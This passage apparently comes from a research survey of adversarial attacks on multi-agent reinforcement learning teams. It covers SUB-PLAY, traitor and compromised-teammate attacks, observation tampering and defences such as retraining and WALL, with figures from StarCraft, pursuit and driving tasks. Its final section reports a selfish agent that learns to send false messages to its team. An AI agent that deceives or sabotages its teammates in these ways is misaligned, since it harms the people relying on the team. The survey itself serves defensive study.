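where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k predators from N. With three predators and μ = 0.75, the prey sees none of them less than 2% of the time. A policy for that subgame, trained only on its own experience, would learn very little.

SUB-PLAY therefore copies experience between subgames. Each recorded step (observation, action, reward and next observation) goes into the store of the subgame where it occurred, and with some probability into the others as well. For a step from subgame j, the probability of a copy reaching an under-supplied subgame k is

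(λ − OR_k + σ)^(|j − k|/√(N + 1)), kept between 0 and 1.

Here λ is a setting, 0.5 in these experiments, and σ is the standard deviation of the shares. A subgame counts as under-supplied if its share is at most λ; the others receive fewer copies under a different rule. Under the formula, rare subgames receive more experience, and more of it comes from neighbouring subgames, which are most similar. In one measured case with three predators, the shares for the prey seeing 0, 1, 2 and 3 of them were 0.04, 0.08, 0.24 and 0.65. The subgame in which the prey sees no predators would then receive roughly 85% of the steps in which it sees one and roughly 60% of those in which it sees all three.

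Under a distance limit, the shares change as the prey learns, because its movements determine which predators come within range. During one training run, the share of time with no predator in view rose from 0.03 to 0.14. To account for these changes, the attacker keeps a running average of the shares and updates it after each episode. For each subgame, it also keeps only the policy that has done best in tests so far.

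To combine the policies at the end, each prey simply counts the predators it can see at every step and uses the policy for that number. An observer could easily notice this switching, but the attacker has no reason to hide it because the prey are the attacker's own agents.

### How much damage it did

Ma and colleagues scored the predators by catch rate (the share of episodes in which they caught the prey) and average collisions with prey per episode. They tested five combinations of team sizes, training policies with both MADDPG and DDPG, a related method in which each agent learns on its own. Their baseline was scripted prey that moved at a fixed speed in one direction until it hit something. The table gives averages. Its third column combines the two scores, and its fourth shows how much larger the drop from the baseline was under SUB-PLAY than under Victim-play.

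| Limit on what the prey sees | Game | Predators' score under SUB-PLAY, as a share of the baseline | Extra drop compared with Victim-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Predator-prey | 52.0% | 32.2% |
| Distance | Predator-prey | 55.7% | 27.2% |
| Region | World Communication | 59.1% | 50.2% |

One setting makes these percentages easier to picture. Three MADDPG predators chase two prey that can see only a short way:

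| Prey policy | Catch rate | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 94.2% | 13.5 |
| Self-play | 93.6% | 14.3 |
| Victim-play | 72.8% | 6.2 |
| SUB-PLAY | 56.3% | 3.1 |

Prey trained by self-play did no better than the scripted prey, even though it could observe the whole game during training. Prey trained with SUB-PLAY did much better than either, but the predators still caught it in more than half the episodes. The predators' performance fell heavily, but they did not fail almost completely, as the humanoid runner did. This example also somewhat overstates SUB-PLAY's benefit, since its advantage over Victim-play here is well above the average for distance limits.

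Splitting the game into subgames did not by itself improve on Victim-play. In a setting with 25% uncertainty, the predators' catch rate was 83.0% with separate policies that shared no experience, compared with 78.2% for Victim-play. Sharing experience lowered the rate to 61.7%, which was most of the gain, because it gave each policy enough to learn from. Keeping the best policy for each subgame lowered it further, to 57.9%.

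Ma and colleagues also compared SUB-PLAY with two improved versions of Victim-play, both of which had information that SUB-PLAY lacked. One had access to the predators' rewards, and the other, modelled on the Go attack, could train against six saved versions of the predators. SUB-PLAY still achieved the lowest catch rate in 65 of the 100 settings, followed by the version with saved predators, with 22.

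Surprisingly, the attack still worked when the prey could not see the predators. Replays suggest this is because the prey learned to flee at full speed to the edge of the field, each from a different direction, and to stay there while dodging predators and obstacles. In World Communication, the prey ignored the food and the forest. Since the prey is faster than the predators, some of this is good evasion that a person might have thought of, but the scripted prey in the baseline did not attempt it.

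Against scripted predators, however, the SUB-PLAY prey was caught more often than the scripted prey. Its catch rate was 27.5%, compared with 22.5% for the scripted prey, under the short distance limit, and 43.9% compared with 30.4% in World Communication. Like the Go adversaries, it was strong against the kind of opponent it had trained against. Its success against learned predators therefore depended at least partly on their particular behaviour, rather than on a general ability to escape.

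Training the MADDPG predators took 32 hours on average, while training SUB-PLAY to find those habits took 46 minutes, about twice as long as Victim-play. An attacker can shorten the training by using fewer subgames. In tests with three predators under distance limits, going from one subgame to four lowered the average catch rate from 73.6% to 59.3%, and most of that drop came from adding the second subgame.

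### Retraining, ensembles and fine-tuning

The most natural defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the humanoid runner, and the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner got worse against a normal blocker. Mixing normal and adversarial opponents during retraining reduced this decline, though the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, up from just under half before retraining. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner.

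The new adversaries won by lying down and tripping the runner, whereas the old one had made it fall without contact. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had removed one kind of weakness, and suggested training against a large and growing pool of adversaries. Ma and colleagues, however, found that adversarial policies still worked against the pursuit team after five rounds of retraining. They explain that no theory shows retraining brings a policy closer to equilibrium, so it may just move the weakness elsewhere.

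Retraining can also make the predators in the burrow game easier to exploit. If they train against prey that always runs to B, their best response is to always guard B, and they catch this prey in every episode. But new prey that runs to A always escapes, so the predators' exploitability rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

Another approach, called a policy ensemble, is to prepare several policies for the team and switch between them so that the attacker cannot adapt to just one. In the pursuit games, using an ensemble changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3% in every setting when the attacker could practise against all of its policies. The attack therefore does not strictly require a single frozen policy, because a fixed collection of policies also becomes part of the attacker's environment.

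The ensemble helped more when the attacker had trained against only a third of it. Across the 30 settings reported, the change in the attack's effectiveness ranged from a 43% reduction to a 10% increase, with an average reduction of about 13%. The attack became slightly stronger in four settings. Ma and colleagues nonetheless consider ensembles the most practical of the defences they tried, and recommend making the policies more varied and replacing them regularly. Both recommendations follow from the results, but neither was tested. Their remaining defence, continual fine-tuning during use, helped little, apparently because the policy stayed too close to the one the attacker had trained against.

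### A defence with a proof

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, try to make the victim safe against every adversary at once. They also allow for an attacker that controls the other agent only some of the time. At each step, that agent follows the adversarial policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise:

π_α = (1 − ε)·π_normal + ε·π_adversarial.

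With ε = 1 the attacker has full control, as in the work described so far. A smaller ε makes the attack harder to notice. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game, an attack with ε = 0.2 won as often as a full-control attack but changed the victim's observations much less. An attacker may therefore not need to do anything as conspicuous as lying on the floor.

A smaller ε also limits the damage in theory. With rewards between 0 and 1, the victim's expected return cannot change by more than 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, the value Ma and colleagues used, this bound reaches 20 at ε = 0.025. The return can never exceed 20, so the bound gives no guarantee at that ε or above. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1.

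For the defence, they define the exploitability of a victim policy as

Expl(π_ν) = −min V(π_ν, (1 − ε)·π_normal + ε·π_adversarial),

where V is the victim's expected return and the minimum runs over all adversarial policies. This is the victim's worst-case return with the sign reversed. In the burrow game with ε = 1, counting each catch as 1, it is −0.3 for the 70/30 predators and −0.5 at equilibrium. The difference is the same 0.2 as before.

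The victim should make this number as small as possible. Retraining against one adversary does not do that, and training both sides together at the same speed may go round in circles. Liu and colleagues let the two sides learn at different speeds instead. In the simpler version of their algorithm, each round has two steps:

1. The adversary finds its best policy against the current victim.
2. The victim makes one small change to its own policy that improves its return against that adversary.

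In the burrow game, the prey first chooses B, and the predators shift only slightly towards it, from 70/30 to, say, 69/31. They keep shifting as the prey keeps choosing B. Once the predators pass 50/50, the prey switches to A and they step back. From then on, the predators stay within one step of the equilibrium, and smaller steps bring them closer to it.

Finding the adversary's best policy in every round takes a lot of computation, so a second version of the algorithm updates both sides together but gives the adversary a much larger step size, which keeps it close to its best response. Liu and colleagues prove that both versions bring the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, to within any chosen distance δ of the lowest possible value. The number of rounds needed grows as a polynomial in 1/δ, the numbers of states and actions, and two other quantities that describe the game.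 For the simpler version, it grows in proportion to 1/δ².

The proof assumes that each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, so it does not cover neural networks. It also assumes that the agents observe the full state, unlike those in a Dec-POMDP. The starting states must cover the game well enough for learning to reach the states that matter. The mismatch coefficient measures this coverage, and the proof gives no guarantee if the coefficient is unbounded. Finally, the defender must know ε and the other agent's normal policy. Liu and colleagues report that the victim was still much more robust in their experiments with a wrong value of ε, but the proof does not cover that case.

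They tested the method in Kuhn poker, a card game small enough for a computer to search completely, and in RoboSumo. In poker, learning at two speeds gave lower exploitability than learning at one. In RoboSumo, new attackers scored lower against the victim trained at two speeds than against victims trained by self-play, by the related method of fictitious play or at a single speed. The poker result is firmer because a complete search finds the true worst case, while the RoboSumo result shows only how well one learning algorithm could attack. Neither game involves a team. Even the most robust policy may also lose often if the game favours the attacker.

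### Attackers that take no part in the contest

All the adversaries so far compete directly with the victim. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attack through neutral agents instead. In their StarCraft experiments, the victims fight computer-controlled units, while the attacker controls neutral units that do not harm the victims directly. In their driving experiments, the attacker controls other cars on the road. The victims' policies again stay fixed.

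The main problem is finding a reward to train the bystanders on. A direct opponent can use its own score, since its gain is the victim's loss. A bystander has no score in the victims' task and does not know their rewards. Peng and colleagues instead list ways the victims might fail, mainly by suffering damage or running out of time, and reward the attacker for a weighted sum of these, with weights the attacker chooses for each task.

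Bystanders may also be unable to see how the victims are doing at every step. The attack assumes only that they learn the victims' results and condition at the end of each episode. A network with a memory of past observations then estimates how much reward each step deserves, and training adjusts it to make its estimates add up to the final result. If R is the final reward and M(oₜ) is the estimate at step t, the training error is

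(R − Σₜ M(oₜ))².

This spreads one piece of information from the end of the episode over the whole episode. On the StarCraft map with eight victims and two adversaries, training with these estimates converged after about 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million with the reward used in earlier attacks. An outsider could still expect to get far fewer than 2 million episodes against a deployed team, so the attacker would probably need a simulator and a copy of the victims.

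| Task | Victims | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine against one | 1 | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one colossus against 30 zerglings | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, 8m | 8 | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, MMM | 10 | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving | 3 | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 1 | 72% | 28% |

These are large drops, especially in StarCraft. In general, more bystanders did more damage, and teams with harder tasks were easier to disrupt. But the experiments do not clearly show how the bystanders caused the failures. In the driving tasks, the highway had as many hostile cars as victims and the intersection had three times as many, so obstruction alone could account for much of the effect. A masked victim, like the one in the humanoid experiments, would have helped separate confusion from obstruction. Training also gave the victims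 little incentive to guard against bystanders, because the neutral units moved at random.

Retraining worked no better for Peng and colleagues than it had in the earlier studies. On one StarCraft map, it raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. A defence called CAMP, which protects against altered observations, raised a lone marine's win rate under attack only from 4% to 6%. It helped more at the intersection, where it raised the victim's success rate from 28% to 44%.

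PATROL, a defence meant to bring a policy closer to equilibrium in a two-player game, worked much better at first. With it, the marine won 82% of games under attack and 98% without an attack. After the attacker changed the number of bystanders and retrained, the marine's win rate under attack fell to 38%.

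## Compromised teammates and falsified observations since 2020

An adversary can attack a team from inside, either by controlling one member directly or by feeding that member false observations so that its own policy chooses harmful actions. Researchers have studied both methods in cooperative teams since 2020, mostly in StarCraft battles.

### Why one failure spreads

Predators that train together learn to divide the work. One may leave a side of the prey unguarded because a partner has always covered it. If an adversary makes that partner walk away, the team loses a pursuer, and the remaining predators face situations they rarely or never met in training. Their next moves may be poor, and each poor move changes what the others see.

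Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace this weakness to centralised training with decentralised execution. Each agent ends up with its own policy, although the best action for one agent depends on what the others do. From the viewpoint of a compromised teammate m, the behaviour of the whole team in state s is

π(a_m, a_−m | s) = π_m(a_m | s) · π_−m(a_−m | s, a_m),

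where a_−m stands for the actions of all the other agents. The last factor describes how the others would act if they knew what m was doing. Agents trained in the usual way ignore this link, so they are bad at telling a teammate's normal behaviour from abnormal behaviour. An adversary can estimate the factor by watching the team, and then choose actions for m that change the others' behaviour the most.

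The group tested this idea and three simpler attacks on a QMIX team in StarCraft and on MADDPG teams in two games from the same set as predator-prey. The attacks lowered the team's reward by 33% to 89.6%. A 33% drop could happen without any teammates being misled. In one of the games, three agents have to cover three landmarks, so the team would leave a third of them uncovered if one agent stopped working.

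In most of the research on compromised teammates, a low score alone does not show whether the team failed because it lost a member's contribution or because the remaining members reacted badly.

### Controlling one agent through its observations

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a QMIX team on 2s3z, a map where each side has two Stalker and three Zealot units. The attacker could alter only one Stalker's observations.

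Attacks on a single agent often just make its best action less likely. In a team, this may achieve little, because one agent's mistake does not always matter to the others. The attacker also cannot rely on QMIX's estimates of the team's return to find the most harmful action. QMIX learns these estimates on the assumption that every agent chooses its best action, so they become unreliable when one agent does not.

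Lin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two steps. They began by holding the other four policies fixed and training a new policy for the Stalker, with the aim of making the team's reward as low as possible. This is an adversarial policy like those of Gleave and colleagues, except that it controls a teammate. To measure the harm, they let different rules control the Stalker directly for 500 games each:

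| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its original policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network rated worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| The learned adversarial policy | 9.39 | 0% |

The other step is to change the Stalker's observation until its original network picks the action that the adversarial policy has chosen. The observation consists of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. The attacker has white-box access to the network, but changing one number at a time works badly because it tends to move the values of all the actions in the same direction. Increasing the Stalker's apparent health, for instance, may raise the value of every action.

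The attack therefore changes two numbers at once. For a pair i and j, it calculates

S(i, j) = −(gᵢ + gⱼ)(hᵢ + hⱼ).

Here gᵢ is the effect of number i on the value of the target action, and hᵢ is its total effect on the values of all the other actions. A positive S means the pair can raise the target's value while lowering the others' combined value. The attacker shifts the pair with the highest S by a small step and repeats until the target action has the highest value. If that fails, the attacker starts again with a larger step.

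The attack still cannot make the Stalker take some actions, because its network assigns them much lower values than its highest-valued action. To account for this, Lin and colleagues added a penalty λd² to the training error of the adversarial policy, where d is the difference in value between the target action and the highest-valued one. The policy then concentrates on the most important moments and selects less harmful actions elsewhere.

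With the penalty, false observations lowered the team's reward by 10.62, almost as much as the 10.65 that the same policy achieved by controlling the Stalker directly. The win rate fell from about 99% to 0%. The changes to the 96 numbers added up to 8.33 on average. When the step size was fixed at 0.1, however, the team's win rate was 81% under the learned policy and 2% when the attack aimed for the action that the Stalker rated worst. The learned policy therefore worked better only when the attacker could make larger changes.

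These results are strong evidence that an attacker with white-box access can control an agent through its observations, but weaker evidence that the agent then misleads its teammates. Random actions by the Stalker already reduced the win rate to 3.4%, probably because a team of five can hardly win when one member doesn't fight. In replays, the compromised Stalker hid until its team was nearly beaten and then walked towards the enemy to be killed. It only sometimes lured teammates away. The win rate also overstates the damage, since the average reward fell by about half.

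### Different attacks leave different behaviour

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that a team is robust only if it withstands attacks on its observations, rewards and actions. They tested each type of attack separately on QMIX and MAPPO teams, using two maps: 2s3z and one with 11 marines on each side.

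The observation attack moved every number in the agent's observation by 0.05 in the direction that made its best action less attractive. The reward attack reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training episode. The action attack trained one agent, the "traitor", to make the team lose while its teammates' policies stayed fixed. The table gives the win rates over 32 games.

| Map and algorithm | No attack | Altered observations | Reversed rewards | Traitor |
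|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 marines, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 11 marines, MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

Agents with altered observations still appeared to fight normally, but they no longer worked together. MAPPO teams withstood the attack much better than QMIX teams. Since agents trained by the two algorithms use identical networks when they act, Guo and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the centralised part of training. They also write that the attack pushed win rates below 15%, but this is true only of the QMIX teams.

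Teams trained on reversed rewards learned to run away. In StarCraft, the largest rewards come from damaging and killing enemies, so reversing them teaches the agents to avoid a fight. This helps explain why the attack did much more harm than in Han and colleagues' network experiments, where reversed rewards only delayed learning. But fleeing did not always keep the agents alive. The QMIX team lost about 2 of its 11 marines per game, while the MAPPO team lost all 11 and killed almost no enemies.

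The traitor stayed behind its team while the others attacked. Once they were dead, it walked forward and died too. Results on the map with 11 marines suggest how much the team had come to depend on it. On the standard version of this map, a team of 10 trained marines beats 11 enemies almost every time, but here 10 loyal marines and a traitor nearly always lost to 11. A shortage of fighters cannot fully explain these losses, because 10 marines are enough when they have trained as a group of 10. It remains unclear how much the traitor misled the others. Testing the same team with one marine removed at the start would help show this.

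### Isolating one agent's influence on the rest

A compromised agent that learns only from the outcome of the battle gets little information about which of its actions misled a teammate. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds a reward for influencing each victim. The attack, Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), is named after minority influence, the social psychology term for a small group swaying a larger one.

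The attacker controls one agent but cannot choose which. It does not know the victims' weights or rewards. The attacker can see the full state while training the adversarial agent in a simulator, but afterwards that agent has only its own observations.

A common measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much less uncertain the victim's next action becomes once the adversary's present action is known. If H stands for uncertainty, the measure is

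I = H(victim's next action | state, victims' present actions) − H(victim's next action | state, victims' present actions, adversary's action).

An adversary can increase I without influencing anyone. Suppose a predator guesses which way its partner is about to turn and moves the same way. Its action predicts the partner's, so the last term shrinks and I grows, but the partner does what it would have done anyway. Training changes only the adversary's policy, so it tends to produce this easy solution.

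Li and colleagues therefore drop the last term and keep the first. On its own, the first term would reward the adversary for making the victims less predictable. They replace this aim with a specific target action for each victim, and calculate the extra reward as follows:

1. A network learns to predict each victim's next action from the state and the present actions of all the agents.
2. The attacker averages the predictions over the actions that the adversary's current policy might take, so that matching the victims no longer pays.
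3. The adversary receives more reward the closer this average comes to the target action.

When the victims choose from a list of actions, the extra reward for victim i is −2(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the averaged probability of the target action. If the adversary raises pᵢ from 0.2 to 0.7, the extra reward rises from −1.6 to −0.6. The attacker sums the extra rewards over all victims, multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the adversary's ordinary reward.

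A separate learning agent, which Li and colleagues call an oracle, chooses the targets. It observes the full state and learns by trial and error which combination of victims' actions leads to the worst result for the team. An action that looks bad for one victim may do little harm to the team, so the oracle learns from the adversary's long-term reward. It trains together with the adversary and adapts to how much influence the adversary has. In one StarCraft battle, it gave fairly definite targets to two easily influenced victims. Its targets for a third, less responsive victim varied more and mainly kept that victim from taking its best action. The attacker doesn't need the oracle after training.

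AMI outperformed four rival attacks in 10 of 12 tasks. Six were StarCraft battles, and six had separate agents control the joints of a simulated robot. In a battle of 10 marines against 11, the loyal marines split up, reached the enemy at different times and shot at different targets instead of concentrating their fire. These are failures of the loyal agents, so they are better evidence of influence than a Stalker that hides. Dropping the misleading term also proved important, since an adversary rewarded for ordinary mutual information often did worse than one with no influence reward.

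Li and colleagues also tested AMI on 10 small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place from scattered positions in an indoor arena. Both the team and the adversary trained in simulation, and their policies stayed fixed on the real robots. The researchers ran each attack 10 times. Under the rival attacks, the adversary drove away and the other robots gathered as usual. Under AMI, one robot joined the adversary instead of the main group. The adversary's reward, which increased with the distances between the robots, was significantly higher under AMI than under any rival attack.

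In this test, an adversarial teammate trained in simulation could still mislead a physical robot, which Li and colleagues believe nobody had demonstrated before. But the effect was modest, since most of the robots still found one another.

### Traitors that get in the way

In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) add traitors to a team instead of converting existing members. One, two or three traitors join six or eight trained marines fighting an equal number of enemies. Because all the original marines remain on the team, any fall in the win rate must come from what the traitors do to them or to the battle.

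The traitors cannot shoot their teammates, but they can bump into them. Their reward is the victims' reward with its sign reversed, plus a bonus for pushing the victims into unfamiliar positions. To measure unfamiliarity, a network learns to reproduce the output of another, fixed network for each arrangement of the victims. It makes larger errors on arrangements that it has seldom seen. If N(s) is the error in state s, the bonus for moving to state s′ is

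γN(s′) − N(s).

The bonus depends on the difference between two states, so most of it cancels out over an episode and the traitors' best policy stays the same. The traitors can find that policy faster without learning to seek novelty for its own sake.

The trained traitors collided with the marines at the start of the battle, then moved back and forth at the edge of their view. They lowered the win rate more than traitors that stood still, moved at random or were trained without the bonus. Their advantage over those trained without the bonus was clearer with two or more traitors. The results are hard to compare with those of the other attacks because they are shown as learning curves without exact win rates.

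### Attacking the agents that come to help

A team may cope with the loss of one member if the others step in. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that targets this response. The attacker overrides the action of one randomly chosen agent for a single step and then, for the next three steps, the actions of the agents most likely to respond. On most of the maps tested, the attacker could do this only once or twice per battle.

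The attacker uses the team's value function Q_tot, which estimates the return that the team can expect from a state and a set of actions. An override replaces an agent's action with the one that gives the lowest Q_tot. If a is the team's original set of actions and ã the set after the override, the estimated loss is

ΔQ = Q_tot(s, a) − Q_tot(s, ã).

To choose the next targets, the attacker calculates how one training update in response to this loss would change each of the other agents' value estimates. It converts the old and new estimates into action probabilities and selects the agents whose probabilities would change most, without waiting to see how they actually move. In tests on two maps, this method did more damage than choosing the agents nearest to the first victim.

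The moment of attack matters as well. A Transformer, a type of network suited to sequences, predicts the coming states, and the attacker uses them to estimate the total loss over the four steps of an attack. It makes this estimate for the present step and each of the 19 that follow. The probability of attacking now, at step t, is

exp(ΔQₜ/T) / Σₗ exp(ΔQₗ/T),

where ΔQₗ is here the total loss from an attack that begins at step l, and the sum runs over all 20 steps. A low value of the temperature T makes the attacker wait for the most damaging moment, while a high value makes the timing more random. If there were only two candidate steps, with a loss of 2 now and 1 later, the probability of attacking now would be 88% at T = 0.5, the setting that Lee and colleagues chose.

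They also used the attack in a training method, WALL, which continues to train an existing QMIX team while the attack overrides some of its actions. They compared WALL with several other ways of making teams robust. One of these, ROMANCE, trains a team against EGA, an attack that combines a varied set of attackers but hits only one agent at a time. The table shows average win rates over six StarCraft maps.

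| How the team trained | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Ordinary QMIX's win rate under Wolfpack varied widely between maps. The team won only 11.4% of its battles on 8m and 10.4% on MMM, but 84.4% on a map with three units a side. Some of the attack's advantage over EGA probably comes from hitting several agents at once. Its choice of targets and timing also contributes, since choosing both at random did less damage on 8m and MMM.

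WALL performed better than every other method in the comparison, even against attacks those methods had trained on. In one replay, agents not under attack learned to protect those that were. Gleave and colleagues and Peng and colleagues had found that retraining made victims worse at the normal task, but WALL did not have this effect.

The good results may be partly because the attack is limited enough for the team to learn from. It lasts a few steps, and the attacker chooses its first victim at random, which produced more robust teams than always choosing the victim that would harm the team most. Attacking too many agents at once made learning worse.

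The attackers in the final tests came from separate training runs, so the WALL team had not faced them, but they still followed the Wolfpack procedure. An attacker free to learn a different strategy against the finished WALL team would be a harder test, and such attackers defeated the retrained humanoid runners and pursuit teams. Wolfpack is also better suited to training a team than to attacking someone else's, because it requires the team's value function and the ability to override several agents.

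### Attacking without knowing what the agents do

An outsider who can tamper with observations may know very little about the team. Earlier black-box attacks generally train a substitute for the victim's policy and use it to calculate the false observations, as the attacker did in Han and colleagues' study of network defence. This requires either access to the training environment or a record of what the agents observed and did. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, even a 2026 black-box attack by Jianming Chen and others requires access to observations, actions, rewards and the environment.

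In the constrained attacks, the attacker cannot see the agents' actions or rewards, has no access to their weights or training environment, and cannot query their policies. It does know how many agents there are, how many numbers each observation contains and the range of those numbers. It can raise or lower any number in an observation by up to ε.

In the first of two settings, the attacker can also read the observations. The paper compares this to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts data and changes it on the way. The Misalign attack exploits cooperating agents often seeing parts of the same situation. If false observations show two agents a moving target in different places, they may never meet at the right spot to intercept it.

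The attacker first collects observations from 5,000 steps of normal activity and trains a network f to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. For n agents, the average prediction error is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²,

where oᵢ is agent i's observation and o₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. A low error means that the observations agree. During the attack, f stays fixed, and at every step the attacker makes 10 small adjustments to the observations to push L as high as it can within the limit ε. Nothing in this calculation refers to what the agents will do. The attacker simply assumes that agents with conflicting views will cooperate badly.

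In the more restricted setting, the attacker can alter the observations but not read them, as when someone sends a false GPS signal. The Hadamard attack then shifts each agent's observation in a different direction. With two agents, two numbers per observation and ε = 0.1, it could add (0.1, 0.1) to one observation and (0.1, −0.1) to the other. These changes are at right angles. For larger teams, a Hadamard matrix, which is a grid of +1s and −1s, supplies similar patterns.

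The tests covered 22 tasks:

| Tasks | Number | What the team does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 10 | Collects food on a grid, in some versions only if all agents act together | In six tasks, Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat an attack that imitates the victims' policy |
| Warehouse | 6 | Fetches requested shelves | Close to the imitation attack in five tasks |
| StarCraft | 6 | Fights enemy units | Misalign beat the imitation attack at many values of ε in five tasks, and came close to a white-box attack in two |

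The imitation attack in this comparison had access to the agents' actions as well as their observations, so matching it is a good result. Misalign needed surprisingly little data, often only 1,000 steps. It worked less well when the agents' views hardly overlapped, because f then had little to learn from. In the foraging tasks with a limited view, Hadamard did as well as Misalign or better without reading anything, but on three of the StarCraft maps it was hardly better than random noise.

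An attack can also slow a team without stopping it. At ε = 0.2, Misalign lengthened foraging episodes by 2% to 139%. The three largest increases were in tasks where the agents had to collect food together. At some smaller values of ε, episodes on two of the larger grids became slightly shorter.

The attacker can lower the risk of detection by targeting only some of the agents. It picks those whose observations f predicts best, on the theory that they hold the information most widely shared in the team. Misalign remained effective when it targeted at least half the team. Choosing targets this way also strengthened the Hadamard attack, lowering returns by a further 11.5% on average in foraging and by just over 6% in the other two groups. The paper does not examine whether a defender would notice the altered observations or how an attacker would gain the ability to change them.

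### What may carry over to pursuit and network defence

Lin and colleagues, Guo and colleagues and the CuDA2 and Wolfpack experiments all used StarCraft, and neither AMI nor the constrained attacks were tried on a pursuit task. The closest tests to pursuit are the two games that Liu, McCalmon and colleagues took from the predator-prey set, the gathering robots, and the foraging tasks where all agents must act together. Foraging resembles a joint catch, but the food does not flee. The backdoor experiment by Fang and colleagues gives more direct evidence on a compromised pursuer, since the rest of the team caught fewer evaders. SUB-PLAY also attacked pursuit teams, but with the prey as the attacker.

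Pursuit has the features that these attacks exploit, since predators in the continuous game see one another and often have to agree on where the prey is. Misalign and AMI would therefore be natural attacks to try there.

Lin and colleagues repeated their attack on the continuous numbers alone and saw little difference, but that result is not evidence about a network defender that observes only bits, as in CAGE 2. Their search for a few influential entries could probably be adapted to flipping bits, much as Han and colleagues' attacker chose which nodes to misreport. Such a search requires white-box access, which an attacker would have against any team that used the public weights of KEEP or H-MARL Expert unchanged.

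Misalign is likely to be weaker against a CAGE 4 team. The blue agents watch separate parts of the network, so f would probably have little to learn from.

A compromised blue agent also has fewer ways to mislead its teammates than a marine whose position they can see. It could influence them by letting an intruder spread from its zone, blocking connections that other zones need, or sending false messages. But it can do a lot of direct damage without influencing anyone, for instance by restoring healthy machines or ignoring an intruder.

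The Wolfpack method of attacking the agents that respond to an initial attack would matter most if the defenders cover for one another. In CAGE 4, each zone has only one defender, so a failure there may go uncorrected even without a further attack. The method also needs a value function that splits into separate estimates for each agent, as in QMIX. An attacker facing a network defence team trained in another way would need a different way to predict which defenders will respond.

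## False and altered messages between agents since 2020

Agents in a team send messages to share information that some of them cannot observe. A predator may report where it has seen the prey, or a network defender may warn its neighbour of an intruder. The receiver often has no other source for this information, so it cannot easily tell whether a message is true.

An adversary can exploit this in several ways:

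- A member of the team can lie. Its messages are false from the start, but they come from a sender that the others trust.
- An outsider can intercept honest messages and alter them before they arrive.
- An outsider can block messages, for example by jamming a radio link or flooding the channel with traffic.

A digital signature can reveal that someone altered a message in transit, but an agent that sends false messages can still sign them correctly. If an attacker blocks a message, the receiver may notice that it is missing but still won't have the information.

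### A selfish agent that learns to lie

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave one member of a team a selfish goal and found that it learned to send false information. The agents move on a grid, see only a small area around them and communicate with any agent within range. Each agent uses a neural network to turn its observation into a list of numbers, which it sends to its neighbours. They combine this list with their own and pass the result on.

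The agents had three tasks. In the first, six agents had to visit every free square, and an agent earned a reward each time it was the first to reach a square. The second was the same except that only squares in the right-hand half counted. In the third, 16 agents each had to reach their own goal and stay there, and no two agents could occupy the same square.

Training had two stages. A cooperative team first learned to maximise the sum of everyone's returns. Blumenkamp and Prorok then froze its policies, replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own return, and trained that agent with the gradient

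g = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · Aₙ ].

Here πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ when the team's observations are z, and Aₙ is how much better the selfish agent is doing than expected. The derivative ∇ is with respect to the selfish agent's weights only, but the sum includes the other agents because their actions depend on the messages they receive. If a message leads a teammate to do something that benefits the selfish agent, training makes similar messages more likely.

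The table gives the average return per agent. In the columns marked "silent", the selfish agent could not send messages to the others.

| Task | Honest team | Team with silent selfish agent | Team with selfish agent that sends messages | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, sending messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting all squares | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Visiting the right-hand half | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
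| Reaching separate goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

The silent agent is just as selfish as the one that sends messages, so the additional damage in the next column must come from the messages. Sending messages raised the selfish agent's own return by 112% to 229%.

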